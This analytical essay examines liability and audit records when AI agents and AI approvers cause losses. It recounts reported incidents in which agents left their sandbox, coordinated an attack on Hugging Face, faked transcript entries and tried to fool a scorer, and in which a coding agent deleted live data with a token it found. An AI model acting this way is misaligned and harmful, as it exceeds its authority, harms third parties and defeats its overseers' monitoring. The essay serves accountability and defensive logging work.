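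Each agent receives part of the authority and keeps whatever it does not pass on. Suppose the company gives its agent 0.8 of the authority, and the agent passes 0.5 of what it received to a subagent. The agent's share is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the subagent's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

These shares add up to 0.8, although Sun states that the shares always add up to one. Each share except the last equals one product of degrees minus the next, so when we add them, everything cancels except α₁. The missing 0.2 is the authority that the originator kept. Adding a share of 1 − α₁ for the originator brings the total to one and includes the party that a customer would probably sue first.

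Sun also proves that no single agent bears all the accountability if every degree is below 1. The result is correct, though the proof's upper limit on an agent's share is looser than necessary. That limit rises towards 1 as the chain gets longer, but no agent's share can exceed the largest degree in the chain. With degrees of at most 0.8, the proof's limit for two agents is 0.96, while the true maximum is 0.8.

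A bigger problem for anyone dividing a loss is that the formula measures delegation, not fault. The agent and the subagent get 0.4 each whether the agent carefully checked the subagent's work or ignored an obvious warning. The corrected formula also reduces the company's share as it hands over more authority, reaching zero at a degree of 1. A court would be more likely to see granting unlimited authority over customers' records as a sign of carelessness.

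The formula doesn't account for an approver either. Vendor B's reviewer received a request it could refuse, not part of the task from Vendor A's agent. If we treat the reviewer as the next link in the chain, the result depends on the degree we choose. With 0.8 for Vendor A's agent and 1 for the reviewer, the reviewer gets 0.8 and the agent gets nothing. With 0 for the reviewer, the shares are reversed. The facts of the deletion don't determine which number to use, so Vendor A and Vendor B could each produce a calculation that clears its own system.

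## Applying the tests to real incidents

The storage deletion case is invented, so we can state what everyone knew. After a real loss, an investigator has to find out from the surviving records who proposed the action, who approved it, what the approver knew and who could have stopped it. In 2026, companies and outside investigators published useful accounts of three sets of events. OpenAI's agents gave each other permission to attack another company, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted live data without asking anyone, and Anthropic's classifier blocked several harmful actions.

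### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent has to use a known flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It put the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

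By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages through a service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to reach parts of its live systems and copy private code and data. The investigation is based on six days that two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague spent at OpenAI.

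Most of these agents wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for not using the specified flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

### Permission from one agent to another

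The agents developed something like an office approval process. They assigned tasks, named owners for shared resources, and posted HOLD, VETO and STOP messages. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

Sometimes this process worked well. One team had a file that only the agent that owned it was supposed to change. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate checked how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file after nobody objected. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and treated silence as consent.

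None of these agents could authorize another to attack Hugging Face, no matter how many of them agreed. OpenAI had told each agent to attack one program using one flaw, so no agent had any wider permission to pass on. OpenAI could not have given that permission either, because only Hugging Face could consent to someone entering its systems. One agent correctly described the limit in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

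A veto differs from an approval because an agent needs nobody's permission to leave someone else's system alone. One agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and asked the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. The veto protected the dataset's owner from a deceptive request, even though the agent that issued it had no authority and, according to METR, had probably joined the attack itself.

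The agents' permissions influenced what other agents did. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour. Another agent found credentials for a cloud service, noted that nobody had posted a HOLD, and apparently concluded it was free to find out what they gave access to.

On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature can show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender had the right to permit anything. At least once, an agent ran a script because the message looked signed, without verifying the signature, and then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization. An investigator searching the log for approvals would find this one, although nobody with authority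 had given it.

Ali cites the agents' conventions as a reason to study who may overrule whom in groups of AI agents. Ali's stricter rule, which gave no weight to an unsupported assertion, would have rejected an approval like this.

The message board's approval also affected the investigation. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described it as a routine test. METR relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the one that summarized this episode did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. Another agent that METR had review the episode suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because the board had approved the change.

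METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer deliberately understated the deception. The incident is still a clear example of responsibility laundering, because approval from agents with no authority made an attack look less serious to an AI reviewer. That reviewer also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so it was a poor choice for an independent check.

### The decisions that people made

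OpenAI could stop its own tests, so its staff's decisions to let them continue carried authority. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI later established that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before.

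Heavy use by the agents then caused an outage on July 4, and responders discovered the administrator access the next day. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and set up a fresh copy. It allowed the tests to resume on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found a new way to leave messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had seen it on June 27.

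If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could argue, without identifying one person who knew everything, that a reasonable company would have shared the responders' discovery before restarting the tests. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and that the later attack used different ones. That reply would be stronger if the responders had found only a software flaw. But they had also seen agents cooperate to get around their restrictions, and fixing one flaw does not stop agents from looking for another.

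Around May 26, an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and unauthorized internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It could not rely on the agents to raise the alarm. METR found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

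The attack is weak evidence of how well Auto-review works, because OpenAI did not use Auto-review in these tests. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. METR did not assess the safeguards, but it thinks the cybersecurity classifiers OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Auto-review alone might have missed the early stages, when the agents were misusing a service they could already reach.

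The published records describe the agents in far more detail than the people. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It estimates that these covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

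By contrast, OpenAI attributes the advice of June 27 only to its on-call staff, and METR says only that OpenAI approved the restart. Neither description shows what those people had read before they decided. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident. An outsider can therefore learn a lot about why an agent joined the attack but very little about why a person let the tests continue, and the person's reasons matter more for deciding who is responsible.

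### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he accuses the company of deceiving people about safety and of creating a public nuisance by endangering the public. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

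The state is holding OpenAI responsible for how it built and tested its models, so the state should not need to prove which agent gave permission to which. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the agents' conduct was an independent cause that relieves it of responsibility. If AB 316 applies to the state's claims, OpenAI also can't argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

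OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it makes the attack look more foreseeable. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", and Boone says Bonta also cites an October report that OpenAI's internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. The weakness in this evidence is that only what OpenAI knew before the attack can show that it should have foreseen it. Later incidents are better evidence that a court should order changes now.

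These are still allegations, and even if the state won, Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim to be compensated. OpenAI could then ask the court to consider other parties' fault, including that of the maker of the package service and the people who left credentials exposed. Flaws in Hugging Face's own systems might also reduce what it could recover.

Legal pressure may eventually fill some gaps in the public record. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says 15 states were seeking more information about the incident. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents. The most useful documents would show what staff knew when they let the tests continue in June and restart in July.

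### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. The agent found a token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the backups were lost with it. This took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm the deletion.

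This incident is close to the running example, but without Vendor B's reviewer. To understand the danger fully, an approver would have needed to know that the token had nothing to do with the task, that the volume held live data, and that deleting it would also destroy the backups. The command might have shown none of this. OpenAI's reviewer might have seen where the token came from because it can read tool outputs, which Claude Code's classifier generally can't.

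An approver could still have found a reason to refuse by comparing the deletion with the task. Fixing a credential in a test environment doesn't normally require deleting a storage volume, and Claude Code's default rule on deleting stored data would probably have blocked the command. A human approver would have needed the software to wait for an answer, because people in the study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues typically took longer than nine seconds to decide.

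Most headlines blamed a rogue AI, according to Brinsa, and the agent produced a written confession that listed the principles it had broken. A language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The confession also draws attention away from four companies that could each have done something to prevent the loss:

- PocketOS, the customer, gave the agent written safety rules but left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it.
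- The cloud provider carried out the deletion without asking for a second confirmation.
- Cursor, the tool maker, supplied an agent that could use the token without asking anyone.
- Anthropic, the model maker, supplied a model that did not follow the written rules.

Brinsa emphasizes access, which points mainly to PocketOS and the cloud provider. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, argues that the leading AI labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host and deploy their models. That argument seems less convincing here because PocketOS could have restricted the token and kept its backups elsewhere, and the provider could have delayed the deletion. None of these measures required making a language model reliable.

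A court would probably not hold Anthropic or Cursor liable just because the agent caused the loss. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to make AI developers pay without proof of carelessness, at least if they consider AI socially useful. A claimant would have to identify a reasonable precaution that each company failed to take. The rental businesses that relied on the database would have their clearest claim against PocketOS, because it was their supplier, although its contracts might limit what they could recover.

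Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has objected to treating AI tools as if they were people. Brinsa reports his claim that when companies said an AI system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. That claim doesn't fit these two incidents well, since the PocketOS agent broke its written rules and OpenAI's agents went far beyond their exercises. But Ferguson's broader objection still holds, because people at PocketOS and OpenAI had set up the systems in which those agents ran.

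Ferguson's record suggests that he would look closely at what an AI company had promised. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because the tool also had lawful uses. He supported its case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. If he took the same approach to Cursor, the company would be in more trouble for advertising that its agent could not delete live data than for selling an agent that was able to delete it.

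### Three actions that Anthropic's classifier blocked

Anthropic describes three cases in which auto mode stopped harmful actions inside the company. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together). It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. In another session, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When a third user asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. After each block, Claude found a safer way or checked with the user.

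The classifier could probably recognize all three dangers from the request and the user's instructions. Full control is much more than read-only access, an internal report does not belong on a public site, and killing processes across 2,000 pods is drastic whatever they are running. Deleting one volume that an agent has labeled unused looks much more ordinary, so these successes are weak evidence that Vendor B's reviewer would catch a false label.

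Anthropic also developed Claude and the classifier and ran them on its own systems, so if the classifier had allowed the mass deletion, there would have been no dispute between vendors. A business that uses auto mode on its customers' data is in a more complicated position because it has to share responsibility with Anthropic.

One of Anthropic's newer rules would make responsibility easier to determine. Under this rule, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside the organization, even if the user asks. Anyone who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so any later investigation can start with that person's decision.

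Anthropic chose these examples and describes each in a sentence or two, without saying what input the classifier received or how many similar actions it allowed. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business customer, have included a denial since mid-May, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. Like an approval rate, that figure does not show how many of the requests were harmful.

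### When an AI approver allows the harm

None of these cases documents an AI approver allowing a particular action that then caused a loss. OpenAI's tests ran without Auto-review, nobody reviewed the PocketOS deletion, and Anthropic's examples are all refusals. The cases therefore don't show how a claim like the customer's against Vendor B would turn out.

The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding of serious harm in 2.4% of its flagged auto-mode sessions. If the grading is roughly right, harmful actions got past auto mode in real work, although some may never have reached the classifier. Anthropic doesn't describe individual cases, so outsiders can't check what information the classifier received or who bore the loss.

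The lack of a well-documented failure is weak evidence that AI approvals are safe. A vendor has good reason to publicize a disaster its product prevented, but much less reason to publicize one its product approved. The log of a wrong approval may look the same as the log of a correct one, so people may blame the agent without asking about the approver. In code review, a bad change may do no damage until months later, after other people have edited the same code. A bank that refunds a mistaken payment may never work out which system approved it.

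Public accounts of an incident can leave out the approval step. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Axios does not say whether a person or another AI system had a chance to stop it.

In the following table, "unanswered" marks what the published accounts discussed above leave open.

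| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | PocketOS | Anthropic's blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the action? | Agents running on two OpenAI models | A Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude |
| Who approved it? | Other agents, without authority; people at OpenAI let the tests continue and restart | Nobody | Nobody, because the classifier refused |
| What did the approver know? | Responders knew about the message board on June 27; what the person who approved the restart knew is unanswered | There was no approver | Unanswered, beyond the mismatch that Anthropic describes in the billing case |
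| Who could have stopped it? | OpenAI, which had warnings from late May | PocketOS, the cloud provider, Cursor and perhaps Anthropic | The classifier, which did |
| What do the records show? | A great deal about the agents and little about the people | The main events; how the companies shared the cost is unanswered | A short description of each block; how many similar actions the classifier allowed is unanswered |

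## What the record must contain

The published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face describe OpenAI's agents in detail but don't establish what the person who approved the restart knew. Nobody can reliably reconstruct that months later, so an approval step has to record it at the time. A good record is linked, forming what is called an audit lineage, so that an investigator can start from the loss and work back through each approval, delegation and instruction to a person or company.

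Ordinary agent logs tend to be weakest on the facts an approval depends on. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs usually contain inputs, outputs and timings. Logs record permissions and reasons less consistently, and they often don't preserve the connections between one agent's work and another's.

### What an investigator needs to know

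The investigator has to know exactly what the agent asked to do. "Clear storage" is too vague, so the record must include the full command, the target's permanent identifier, and whether anyone could reverse the effect. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can work out what the call did.

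The record should give the instruction in the employee's own words, because the agent's paraphrase may already contain the mistake. It should also list the limits of that employee's authority and the permissions of the agent's login, which often differ. Sometimes the login does not identify the agent. A survey cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys.

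The most important field in the approver's record is a copy of everything it received, labeled with who wrote each part, because a proposer's own account can change the verdict. Saving this is technically routine, and the logging format in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) already has an event for search results displayed to an agent. Recording what the approver did not see is harder. One practical method is to list the sources relevant to the decision, such as the volume's usage log, and mark each as read, available but unread, or unavailable. If a source was unavailable, the record should name whoever made it unavailable.

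The same request can get a different answer after an update, so the record also needs the versions of the approver's model and policy. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the policy version. The model version is harder to establish from outside. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that common software credentials identify the running machine or container, but not the model inside it. If the vendor hosts the model, the company mostly has to take the vendor's word for the version.

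An approval means little unless the approver could have refused. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organizational chart is not evidence of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, that reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and how to escalate a problem. The record for an AI approver needs similar entries, including what happens if the approver doesn't answer.

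The record should also include earlier refusals and overrides. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the second attempt, an investigator can't tell whether the approval was routine or the agent had found a way around the policy.

Finally, the record should show what ran and which company is responsible for each component. It should name the legal entity, not just the product, because a vendor may have several entities and the customer has to sue a specific one.

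### Connecting the approval to what ran

Suppose the reviewer approves the deletion of volume 4471 at 02:14:07, and the storage system deletes a volume at 02:14:11. In those four seconds, the agent could send a different command, someone could edit a script that the command runs, or an application could start using the volume. If nothing links the approval to the deletion, Vendor B can argue that its reviewer approved something else.

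A hash can close much of this gap. It is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. The reviewer approves the fingerprint of one command for a single use within, say, 30 seconds. The storage system then calculates the fingerprint of the command it receives and rejects the command if the two fingerprints differ. Many current systems lack this link. Otsuka and colleagues note that a call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that authorized it.

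Matching fingerprints prove that the approved command ran, but the same command can have a different effect a few seconds later. If the command runs a script, the fingerprint has to cover the script as well. For a deletion, the approval can also include a condition, such as "only if nothing has written to this volume since the review".

The storage system, not the agent, should record what ran, because an agent can fake entries in its own transcript, as some agents did during the Hugging Face attack. Monitoring from outside the agent avoids this problem, but Wang and colleagues found that it usually captures less about the task behind each action. Few of the systems they reviewed combine monitoring from inside and outside the agent, and anyone investigating an approval needs both.

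### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Suppose Vendor B's reviewer explains its approval with the sentence "Volume is unused and deletion matches the user's request." A language model generated that sentence, which may not describe how the reviewer reached its verdict. In the audit-firm experiment, agents seldom mentioned the objection that had led them to change an estimate. Some tools try to reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues treat these reconstructions as inference because the agent did not produce them.

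The reviewer's stated reason is still worth keeping, because an investigator can compare it with what the reviewer received. If the reviewer cites a usage log that was not in its input, it invented the evidence. Here the reviewer had no source other than the agent and, as expected, repeated the agent's word "unused".

To test Vendor A's defence, an expert might rerun the request with one fact changed, which gives better evidence of what influenced the verdict. A company that wants this option should save the exact input and require Vendor B in the contract to keep old versions of the reviewer available for a set period.

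### The completed record

The following record fills in details that the example has left open, including who kept the reviewer from inspecting the volume.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | Permanently delete volume 4471, with no backup |
| Whose instruction and authority? | "Clear unused storage", from an operations employee at 17:32 the previous day. The employee may order the deletion of unused volumes but not of customer records. The agent's login can delete any volume. |
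| What did the reviewer see? | The command, and a two-line summary by Vendor A's agent calling the volume "unused" |
| What did it not see? | The volume's contents and usage log. The company's storage manager left Vendor B's inspection feature off on 3 March. |
| Which model and policy? | Vendor B's reviewer, version 2.3, with the company's policy 7, which the storage manager adopted |
| What was the verdict? | Approved at 02:14:07. "Volume is unused and deletion matches the user's request." |
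| Could it have refused? | Yes. A refusal would have stopped the deletion and alerted the on-call engineer. |
| Were there earlier refusals or overrides? | None |
| What ran? | The storage system deleted volume 4471 at 02:14:11. The command's fingerprint matched. The last write to the volume was at 01:58. |
| Who answers for each part? | Vendor A for the agent, Vendor B for the reviewer, and the company for the instruction, the settings and the storage |

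With this record, Vendor A can't deny that its agent called the volume unused 16 minutes after something wrote to it. The company can't present the reviewer as an independent check on that claim, because its own manager had left the inspection feature off. Vendor B still has to explain why its reviewer approved an irreversible deletion without inspecting anything. The record doesn't establish who was careless, but the customer's lawyers can use it to identify the person to question about the setting. They would want to know what Vendor B had told that person about it.

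### What a call log would leave out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a typical schema for logging calls between agents. The schema has fields for the calling agent, the agent it called, the identifiers that link the steps, the permissions involved and the outcome, but none for the evidence an approver saw, the reason for its decision or the policy version.

In a log like this, the deletion would look like routine work. The log would show that the maintenance agent called the reviewer and then the storage system, and that both calls succeeded. An investigator could confirm that the reviewer approved the deletion but not whether it had really checked it, so all three companies could cite the approval without anyone having to explain it. The schema is adequate for its general purpose, and a deployer could keep it and attach a separate approval record that uses the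 same identifiers. *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version of the Model Context Protocol, moves toward this by logging each policy evaluation as well as each tool call.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter. The researchers ran groups of AI agents on business tasks in which one participant misled the others through ordinary messages, then tested whether the logs were good enough to identify that participant. Their score rises with correct identifications and falls with false ones. The logs that came with A2A, a common protocol for communication between agents, scored 20.0%. When the researchers added records linking each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next, the score rose to 100%. Across three protocols, the average rose from 29.7% to 95.5%.

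One of the three protocols already had fairly good logs, because a central coordinator kept them. They scored at least 80% on four kinds of problem but only 11.1% on the fifth, whether a participant had the right identity for its role. The logs showed that an agent had joined the session, but not how it was selected or whether it was authorized for the job. Approval logs can have the same weakness if they list a reviewer without showing who authorized it to approve deletions.

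The near-perfect scores probably overstate what a company could achieve, since Liu and colleagues designed both the tasks and the extra records. They also tried to identify the responsible agent, whereas a court needs to identify the responsible company. Real logs can lack even simpler facts. *EAIR* (2026) describes an audit of 100 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks, in which every log had at least one step with no explicit recipient.

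A company can also have all the right logs and still be unable to connect them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system whose auditors could not trace a decision against an applicant back to the documents and checks behind it. The developers solved this by adding the applicant's case number to every tool call, which let the auditors reconstruct any case from its number alone.

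### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record traces responsibility. Each action has a true chain, which runs from whatever carried it out back to the person or organization that started it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record recovers the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the record recovers, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap.

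Suppose a night's work includes four relevant actions, each with a true chain of three links.

| Action | True chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| List the volumes | Storage system, agent, employee | 3 |
| Read the volume's label | Storage system, agent, employee | 3 |
| Approve the deletion | Reviewer, storage manager, company | 1 |
| Delete the volume | Storage system, agent, employee | 2 |

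The record shows two of the four chains in full, so attribution completeness is 50%. The chain depth is (3 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 2.25, out of a possible 3.

Both measures can be high even when the important links are missing. If the agent had also listed volumes 96 more times, with a full chain each time, completeness would rise to 98% and depth to 2.97, but the record would still not show who had authorized the approval or the deletion. A deployer should therefore calculate these figures separately for approvals and irreversible actions.

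The deletion also has two lines of responsibility, one running through the agent to the employee and the other through the reviewer to the storage manager. If the chain had been defined without the reviewer, a record that recovered only the first line would count as complete. Nian and colleagues allow for this by replacing the chain with a network when several components jointly cause an outcome. For approvals, completeness should normally be calculated from the network. This requires knowing the true network, so a deployer can measure completeness more easily in a test than after a real loss.

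Missing fields cause a related problem. Suppose the company's policy forbids deleting any volume that an application has used in the past month. If the log has no field for last use, nobody can tell from it whether a deletion broke the policy, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues prove this as a general result, which is simple but useful. A deployer can take each rule in the approver's policy and check that the record has every field needed to apply it.

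### Trace identifiers and delegated tokens

A trace identifier is a number that every step of one job shares. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, each step is a span, and its record includes which earlier span started it. The project has also published conventions for naming agents' actions and tool calls, so different companies' tools can describe them the same way.

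OpenAI lets companies export Codex's activity in this format, including user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and network requests that the software allowed or blocked. OpenAI's list does not include the transcript that Auto-review reads before deciding, so a company that relies on Auto-review should find out whether it can save that too.

If every system passes the identifiers on correctly, a trace shows which step started which, but not whether a step had permission or what information it relied on. The identifiers are easy to lose when work moves between companies, and a faulty or dishonest system can attach the wrong one.

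Delegated tokens are better evidence of permission. A token is a signed digital pass that an agent presents to another system. In one format that Otsuka and colleagues describe, a "sub" field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and an "act" field names the agent. The storage system can then distinguish a deletion by the employee from one by an agent acting for the employee. Under RFC 8693, the internet standard for exchanging such tokens, a token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but those names are informational only and must not affect access.

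Each agent should pass on no more permission than it received. For example, an agent that may delete unused volumes could let a subagent list volumes, but not delete all of them. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that enforces this over several steps or lets every system in the chain verify who authorized the first one. This is difficult partly because companies describe permissions differently, so software can't always determine whether one permission is narrower than another. A leading draft standard still had the placeholder "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

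In the storage case, even a perfect token could prove only that the employee had let the agent delete volumes, not that the employee meant this volume. It would also leave out the reviewer, which approved the request without passing on the employee's authority. Vendor B's system should therefore sign its own statement of what the reviewer approved, identifying the command by its fingerprint.

### Signatures and tamper-evident storage

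After a million-dollar loss, every company involved has a reason to edit its logs. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against tampering. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, each entry in a hash-chained log includes the fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

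A company that controls an entire hash-chained log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. A simple protection is to send the latest fingerprint to another company every hour. If Vendor B held the company's fingerprint from 03:00, the company could not later rewrite the 02:14 approval without creating a mismatch.

A signature shows that the holder of a key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the entry is true. A statement that volume 4471 was unused is false even if it is signed. A signature also does not show that the signer had any authority, as the signed messages in the Hugging Face attack illustrate. Signing a log after the loss has limited value because it can't rule out earlier changes. None of these methods reveals an event that the software never logged.

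Secure hardware can add proof of which code was running, which would help if Vendor B denied using a particular version of its reviewer. But Otsuka and colleagues stress that such hardware runs a misled agent in the same way as any other, so it doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the user's aims.

Reconstructing this information later is a poor substitute for recording it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method's agent-level attribution score was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods.

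### What current rules require

None of the main rules and guidance on AI logging clearly requires the full record for a deletion like this one. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database. Those logs must include the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, which comes close to recording what an approver saw. These rules do not apply yet, and they would not cover clearing ordinary storage.

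Under the Act, both providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The texts are in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the reviewer's inputs exist only on Vendor B's servers, the company doesn't control them and has no duty to keep them. It may also have no copy, so it should secure access by contract. Six months can also be too short for a lawsuit, since a claimant in England, for example, usually has six years to sue for negligence.

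A deployer also needs to understand the logs it receives. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, explains that providers must tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret these logs.

The United States has mostly produced plans so far. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a February 2026 concept paper from NIST, the federal standards agency, discusses identifying agents, limiting their permissions and making their actions hard to deny later. The paper gives no instructions for doing so. A separate federal initiative to develop common standards began the same month.

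Singapore's guidance is more concrete in places. Its January 2026 framework for AI agents sets out general principles on accountability, transparency, human oversight and data governance. An October 2025 addendum from the country's cybersecurity agency calls for a registry of trusted agents and short-lived tokens, and rules out passing privileges between agents without explicit authorization. A company that followed both could more easily identify the maintenance agent and its permissions, but it might still have no record of what the reviewer read.

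Srinivasan wants legislators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. That would help the customer identify Vendor A and Vendor B. For an approval, the entry should also list the relevant evidence the approver did not receive, because in this case the missing usage log matters more than anything in the summary.

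### Privacy, cost, secrecy and self-serving logs

Keeping everything an approver saw can mean keeping private messages, passwords or customers' records, and storing a lot of such material is itself dangerous. *Clawed and Dangerous* suggests storing hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the contents. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a copy is genuine, but can't use it to recover what the summary said if nobody kept a copy. Hashing also hides short entries less well than it seems to, since someone could guess "unused" and check whether the hash matches.

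Otsuka and colleagues see a deeper conflict, because investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, while privacy often depends on keeping those events separate. Nian and colleagues suggest recording less, redacting and encrypting, but acknowledge that their paper does not establish which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs only for irreversible or high-risk actions, remove passwords, restrict access, and set a deletion date that allows time for claims. Hashes and basic details can be enough for other actions.

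Delay and storage costs are weaker objections for a new system. Nian and colleagues report that a tool that checks each action and writes a signed, hash-chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. They built the tool themselves, and it only partly recorded the chain of delegation, but the delay could be many times longer without mattering much. If each approval needed 50 kilobytes of storage, or about 8,000 words of text, a company with 2,000 requests a day would add roughly 37 gigabytes a year, which costs about a dollar a month to store at typical cloud prices.

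Changing existing systems takes more work. In the financial case, every tool had to accept and pass on the case number, so the developers had to update the tools that couldn't. That is a good reason to design the record before connecting the agent to anything important.

Vendor B may object that its policy and prompts are trade secrets, but the record usually doesn't need their text. A version number and a hash are enough at first. If a court later orders Vendor B to produce the policy under a confidentiality order, the hash can show whether it is the version it used. Vendor B has a much weaker case for withholding the request and summary, because they came from the company's own agent. Keeping no copy of them would mainly shield Vendor B's own decision from scrutiny.

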